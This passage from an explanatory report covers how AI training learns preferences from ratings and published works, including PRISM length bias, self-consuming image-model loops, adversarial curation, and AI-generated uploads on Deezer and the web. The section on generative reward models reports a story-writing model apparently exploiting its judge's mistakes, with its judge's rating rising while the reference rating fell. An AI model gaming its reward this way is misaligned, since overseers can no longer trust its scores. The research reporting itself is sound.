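The agreement was also only with Americans on average. Telling the model a respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children didn't noticeably improve its predictions, and neither did adding the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to subjects such as money, work and risk. The researchers suggest that much of the text a model learns from contains little information about who wrote it, so the model may never have learned how preferences vary with a person's circumstances.

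### What explicit labels miss

Published works and the ratings that developers collect for training are both imperfect records of what people want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities of an AI system's answers, such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. They then talked to several models and rated up to four answers to the same opening message on a scale from 1 to 100.

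Length had the strongest association with the ratings of any feature the researchers measured, though the survey never asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, after the researchers controlled for other features and for which model wrote it. Lists and headings added 1.9 points. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although participants rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100 on average.

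Chen and colleagues are careful not to conclude that people say they want substance and then reward padding. Counting cautious phrases is a poor measure of safety because it had almost no connection with how safe participants thought an answer was. When the researchers instead measured each quality by how other participants perceived each model, people did give higher ratings to models that were strong on the qualities they cared about. The preference for length may also be partly genuine, since half of the answers were 57 words or fewer and more participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones.

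Still, a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to favour long answers with headings, whether readers found them more informative or only more impressive. Upvotes on long Reddit stories are ambiguous in the same way. Ratings have a clear advantage over published works because the developer knows which answers the person was choosing between. But participants typically rate an answer soon after first seeing it, and they may never have to live with the consequences. An author who spends two years on a book has had time to notice where it says something she doesn't mean, though she also has a reputation to protect.

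Participants' own words gave some information that the ratings missed. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. The importance participants had assigned to the seven qualities didn't predict how much length mattered to them. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate each person's taste for length accurately from ratings alone, so a written complaint that an answer was too long was useful evidence, even though nobody had asked for a comment on length.

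## What happens when AI systems learn from the record and add to it?

Until recently, people made nearly all the works in any corpus. Now someone can ask an image generator such as Midjourney for a picture, pick one of the four versions it produces, request it in higher resolution and perhaps post it. JourneyDB, a public dataset for training image models, contains pictures that Midjourney's users picked in this way. A model trained on it learns from an earlier model's output, but only from the part that people liked enough to pick. If people then pick from the new model's pictures and a third model trains on their picks, the effects of their choices accumulate.

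### One picture out of four

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze the long-term result of this loop. They assume that all users share one reward function r and pick each of K outputs with probability proportional to exp(r), as in the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula.

The next model trains only on the picks and copies their distribution perfectly. If K is very large, an output's share in the new model is

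new share = old share × exp(r) ÷ average of exp(r) over the old model's outputs

This is the selection equation again, with the old model's output as the candidate pool. The multiplier has a weaker effect when K is small, and it can never exceed K.

Suppose a model writes 80% mysteries and 20% elegies, the same mix as the magazine's submissions. Its users share the editor's preference for elegies, a reward gap of ln 3. If they choose among very many options, each round triples the odds of an elegy, from 1:4 to 3:4, then 9:4, then 27:4. The table gives the share of elegies after each round, calculated from the mathematical model by Ferbach and colleagues.

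| | Two options | Four options | Very many options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Round 1 | 28% | 34% | 43% |
| Round 2 | 38% | 53% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 50% | 72% | 87% |

With very many options, the first round gives the same mix as the magazine's back issues. But in the loop, the model itself produces the supply, and each round moves that supply towards what users like, so the original surplus of mysteries eventually stops mattering.

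Ferbach and colleagues show that this is equivalent to preference training. If RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength β, the best model gives each output a share proportional to

starting share × exp(r ÷ β)

After t rounds of the loop with very many options, an output's share is proportional to its starting share × exp(t × r). So t rounds produce the same model as RLHF with β = 1/t, without fitting a reward model or keeping the rejected outputs. This is probably the best theoretical case for learning preferences from published works alone, but it holds only if everyone has the same preferences and chooses by the formula.

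The equivalence also means that the penalty weakens with every round. After three rounds, the model behaves as if the reward gap were 3.30 instead of 1.10. Users who would choose a mystery over an elegy a quarter of the time now get mysteries in only 13% of the output, and the next round will reduce that to 5%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that this continues until only the outputs tied for the highest reward remain, in their original proportions. The average of exp(r) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until it reaches the highest value available in the first model's output, where the variance is zero. Two equally popular kinds of story could therefore both last, but if one is even slightly less popular, it eventually disappears. With very many options, a reward gap of 0.1, which means that people prefer one kind 52.5% of the time, doubles the ratio of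 the more popular kind to the less popular one about every seven rounds.

### Mixing human work back in

A real corpus will still contain human work, which slows this shift toward elegies. Suppose half of each round's training data comes from the original mix of 80% mysteries and 20% elegies, and the other half is what users picked from very many options. The share of elegies then settles at 46% instead of approaching 100%.

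Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward in such a mixture still ends up higher than in the original data. They also prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if picked outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs a user chooses from. If users choose from four pictures, the limit is a quarter.

They tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes and cats. A program that recognises the classes stood in for the users. In each round, the image model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on the 2,500 that the program picked. When the program favoured pictures it rated more likely to show a plane, the model was making almost nothing but planes within ten rounds.

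In a second test, the reward was how confident the program was about a picture's class, regardless of which class it was. Some classes were easier for the program to recognise, so the classes became steadily more unequal in size. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the reward still rose before levelling off. Human users could cause the same problem without disliking any subject. If the model draws hands badly and users reject every picture with malformed hands, pictures of pianists will become rare.

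### Sabotage and disagreement

Some people who pick pictures don't want the next model to improve. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's site. They give these saboteurs a separate reward function and find that ordinary users' average reward keeps rising if the saboteurs tend to favour outputs that ordinary users also like, but may fall if the two groups' reward functions are negatively correlated.

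In a CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users liked planes best and cars second. The researchers then reversed a fifth of the recorded preferences. Reversing them at random did limited damage, though the results varied a lot between runs. When the researchers instead chose which ones to reverse, the model ended up producing mostly the classes users liked least, such as horses and ships. The pictures looked about as good as before, so a check on image quality wouldn't have revealed the problem. Adding real photographs moved the mix of classes back towards the mix in the photographs, but not towards what users preferred.

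The formula for saboteurs doesn't depend on malice, so it also applies to honest users with unusual tastes. Suppose most users prefer elegies by ln 3, a minority prefers mysteries by the same amount, and everyone chooses from very many options. If the minority is 30% of users, the model settles at 10% mysteries. If it is 25% or smaller, mysteries disappear. Wei and Zhang warn that a company that filters out suspicious choices might also remove a minority's real preferences, but in this example those preferences can be lost even without filtering.

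### Tastes that follow the output

These results assume that users' preferences stay fixed, but people often come to like what they are used to. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences move slightly towards the model's average output after every round. If nobody adds other data, almost any item can become the permanent winner, provided it starts far enough ahead in both the output and users' preferences. They call this "winner lock-in". We therefore can't tell from the final preferences whether the winner was what people originally wanted most.

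In their main experiment, simulated users began with a preference for planes, and the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. Starting preferences therefore matter, but the experiment hardly tests the effect of changing tastes. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round, so they had changed little by the end, and fixed preferences would have led to much the same result. The researchers did try other rates, which changed how fast preferences moved but not the general pattern.

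When real photographs made up 90% of the training data in each round, both groups of users ended up with a similar, nearly even mix. Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data always leads to a single outcome. With the settings they used, the proof only covers cases where fewer than one in every ten billion training examples is a picked output, but the experiment was stable with one in ten.

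The drawback of this stability is that the model learns very little from its users. The model whose users wanted planes behaved almost the same as the one whose users wanted cats. Whoever chooses the outside data therefore has a large influence on the result. Wei and colleagues use this influence deliberately. Their method finds the cheapest outside data that keeps chosen classes above a minimum. In one test they set a minimum of 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, regardless of what the simulated users preferred. All four stayed above it even though two-thirds of the training data came from the model. An even mix of photographs failed to achieve this when half the data came from the model.

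### A better judge can be a worse teacher

The same exaggeration can happen within a single training run when a model that has learned people's preferences stands in for the people. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), using LitBench's pairs of Reddit stories. They trained a large reference judge on 21,000 pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. They then used its verdicts on other stories to train two types of smaller judge. One gives its verdict immediately, and the other reasons in writing first.

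Each small judge was then used to train a story-writing model. The model wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and the model was trained on the pair with DPO. The reference judge rated the story-writing models during training.

On a fixed set of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight comparisons, the writer trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating. On average, the gap was large enough that the reference judge would prefer that writer's stories about two times in three. Further training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a writer. One reasoning judge worked better for this at 79.2% accuracy than later at 82.3%.

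A fixed test measures a judge's mistakes on existing stories, but a writer in training keeps producing new ones and repeats whatever wins. Suppose a judge slightly overrates stories that end with a funeral. Few human stories end that way, so the error barely affects the judge's test score. But the writer will learn that funerals win, and soon most of the stories the judge sees may end with one. Two judges with equal accuracy on the test can therefore push a writer in different directions, depending on where their mistakes are.

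In one run, a reasoning judge's rating of its writer kept rising while the reference judge's rating fell. By the end, the reference judge would have preferred the writer's earlier stories 85% of the time. This suggests the writer was exploiting its judge's mistakes, but Raychev and colleagues don't explain why the reasoning judges usually did worse. They trained the two types of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The reference judge also gives its verdicts immediately, and may simply prefer the same kinds of stories as the small judges that do the same.

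A different judge, from the same family of models, preferred the stories from the immediate judge's writer in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to even. The experiment is good evidence that a test on existing works doesn't identify the best teacher, but because no people read the stories, it doesn't show which writer readers would like more.

The effect on style is easier to see. In one setting, when the immediate judge's writer was rated highest, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. The judge couldn't penalise this because it compared two stories for one prompt without access to the rest. Readers have the same difficulty when they vote. A thousand people may each upvote a story with a striking first line, but they would all be bored by a site where every story began that way. A reward that scores one work at a time can't represent their wish for variety, even if every vote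 is honest.

### The falling cost of publishing

When a song took a week to write and record, its release was some evidence that its maker valued it. She presumably expected enough money, admiration or pleasure from it to justify a week of work. Someone who generates a song with AI in a minute and uploads it only has to expect enough to justify that minute, so the upload is weaker evidence that she values the song.

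Uploads to the streaming service Deezer suggest how many songs now fall into this category. *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI created uploads* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that the service received about 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025 and almost 75,000 by April 2026. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), Wendel announced for the company that the figure had reached nearly 90,000 by October. On peak days, these tracks made up more than half of everything Deezer received.

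These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening on Deezer. The company also found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, and it believes fraud is the main reason people upload the tracks. If the 85% still holds, real listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. An uploader who fakes plays to collect royalties doesn't need anyone to like the music, and doesn't even need to have heard it herself. Her upload is evidence that she expected to be paid, and because the play count is also false, it can't correct a wrong impression of her motives.

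The low share of listening doesn't show that people dislike AI music, though. Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so fewer people come across them. New uploads also compete with decades of older songs, so half of a day's uploads wouldn't make up half of the listening. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. A competitor would need similar data to check its figures.

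The best estimate for text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training data for language models. Programs that detect AI writing make mistakes, so they used two and estimated their error rates, partly from pages older than ChatGPT. They estimated that by August 2026, about 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained text that an AI system had written or revised.

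Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) applied one of the same detectors to 490,000 English-language pages without that kind of correction. The Next Web (2026) reports that the detector flagged about 10% of pages in a July sample, but more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The two studies' totals for English differ widely, so the exact share is uncertain. The difference between all pages and recent ones matters more to a developer, because a corpus of only new pages would contain a much higher share of machine writing than one covering the whole web.

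Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the sites that other important sites link to most, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. A developer could reduce the machine writing in her corpus by favouring well-connected sites, but she would also lose pages by many of the people whose preferences are already hard to find in a corpus.

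### Is picking a machine's output still a choice?

One can reply that the person still decides what to publish, just as a photographer's choice of picture is meaningful even though she didn't make the mountains. In one respect the evidence is better than a magazine's back issues, because the owner of an image generator can record all four pictures it offered and which one the user picked. The owner gets something close to an explicit label for free.

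People can also be selective when generating work takes little effort. Someone who generates 200 songs and releases one has been far more selective than a band that releases everything it records. The selection probability matters here, and easy generation can lower it as easily as raise it. But a corpus contains only the released songs, so nobody can tell the person who chose one song from the person who uploaded all 200. The rejected options are also lost when a user takes her picture from the generator and posts it on her blog.

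Picking from a menu of four also conveys very little: at most two bits of information, equal to two yes-or-no answers, plus whatever the user wrote in her request. A poet who weighs every word makes hundreds of choices on a page. In a generated work, most of the details come from the model, and the person has only accepted them. A roofing contractor who has a chatbot write his web page wants the page to exist and the phone number to be right. He may not care that it describes his work as "seamless", but the next model will learn from his page that roofers write like that. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to increasingly shape the style of later ones in this way.

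People may also choose a machine's work without knowing it. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries. Among those who use streaming services, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% had at least one such track. The survey and the playlist check covered different people, and one track is a small part of a long playlist, but many listeners who think they have no such music are probably mistaken.

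The mistake matters to some of these listeners, since 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI-generated music. Like Sam with her wasabi, they didn't know what they were choosing. Others chose the song for its sound and wouldn't mind learning where it came from. A developer who finds the track in a playlist can reasonably conclude that the playlist's owner liked the tune, but not that she would have added it if she had known nobody sang it.
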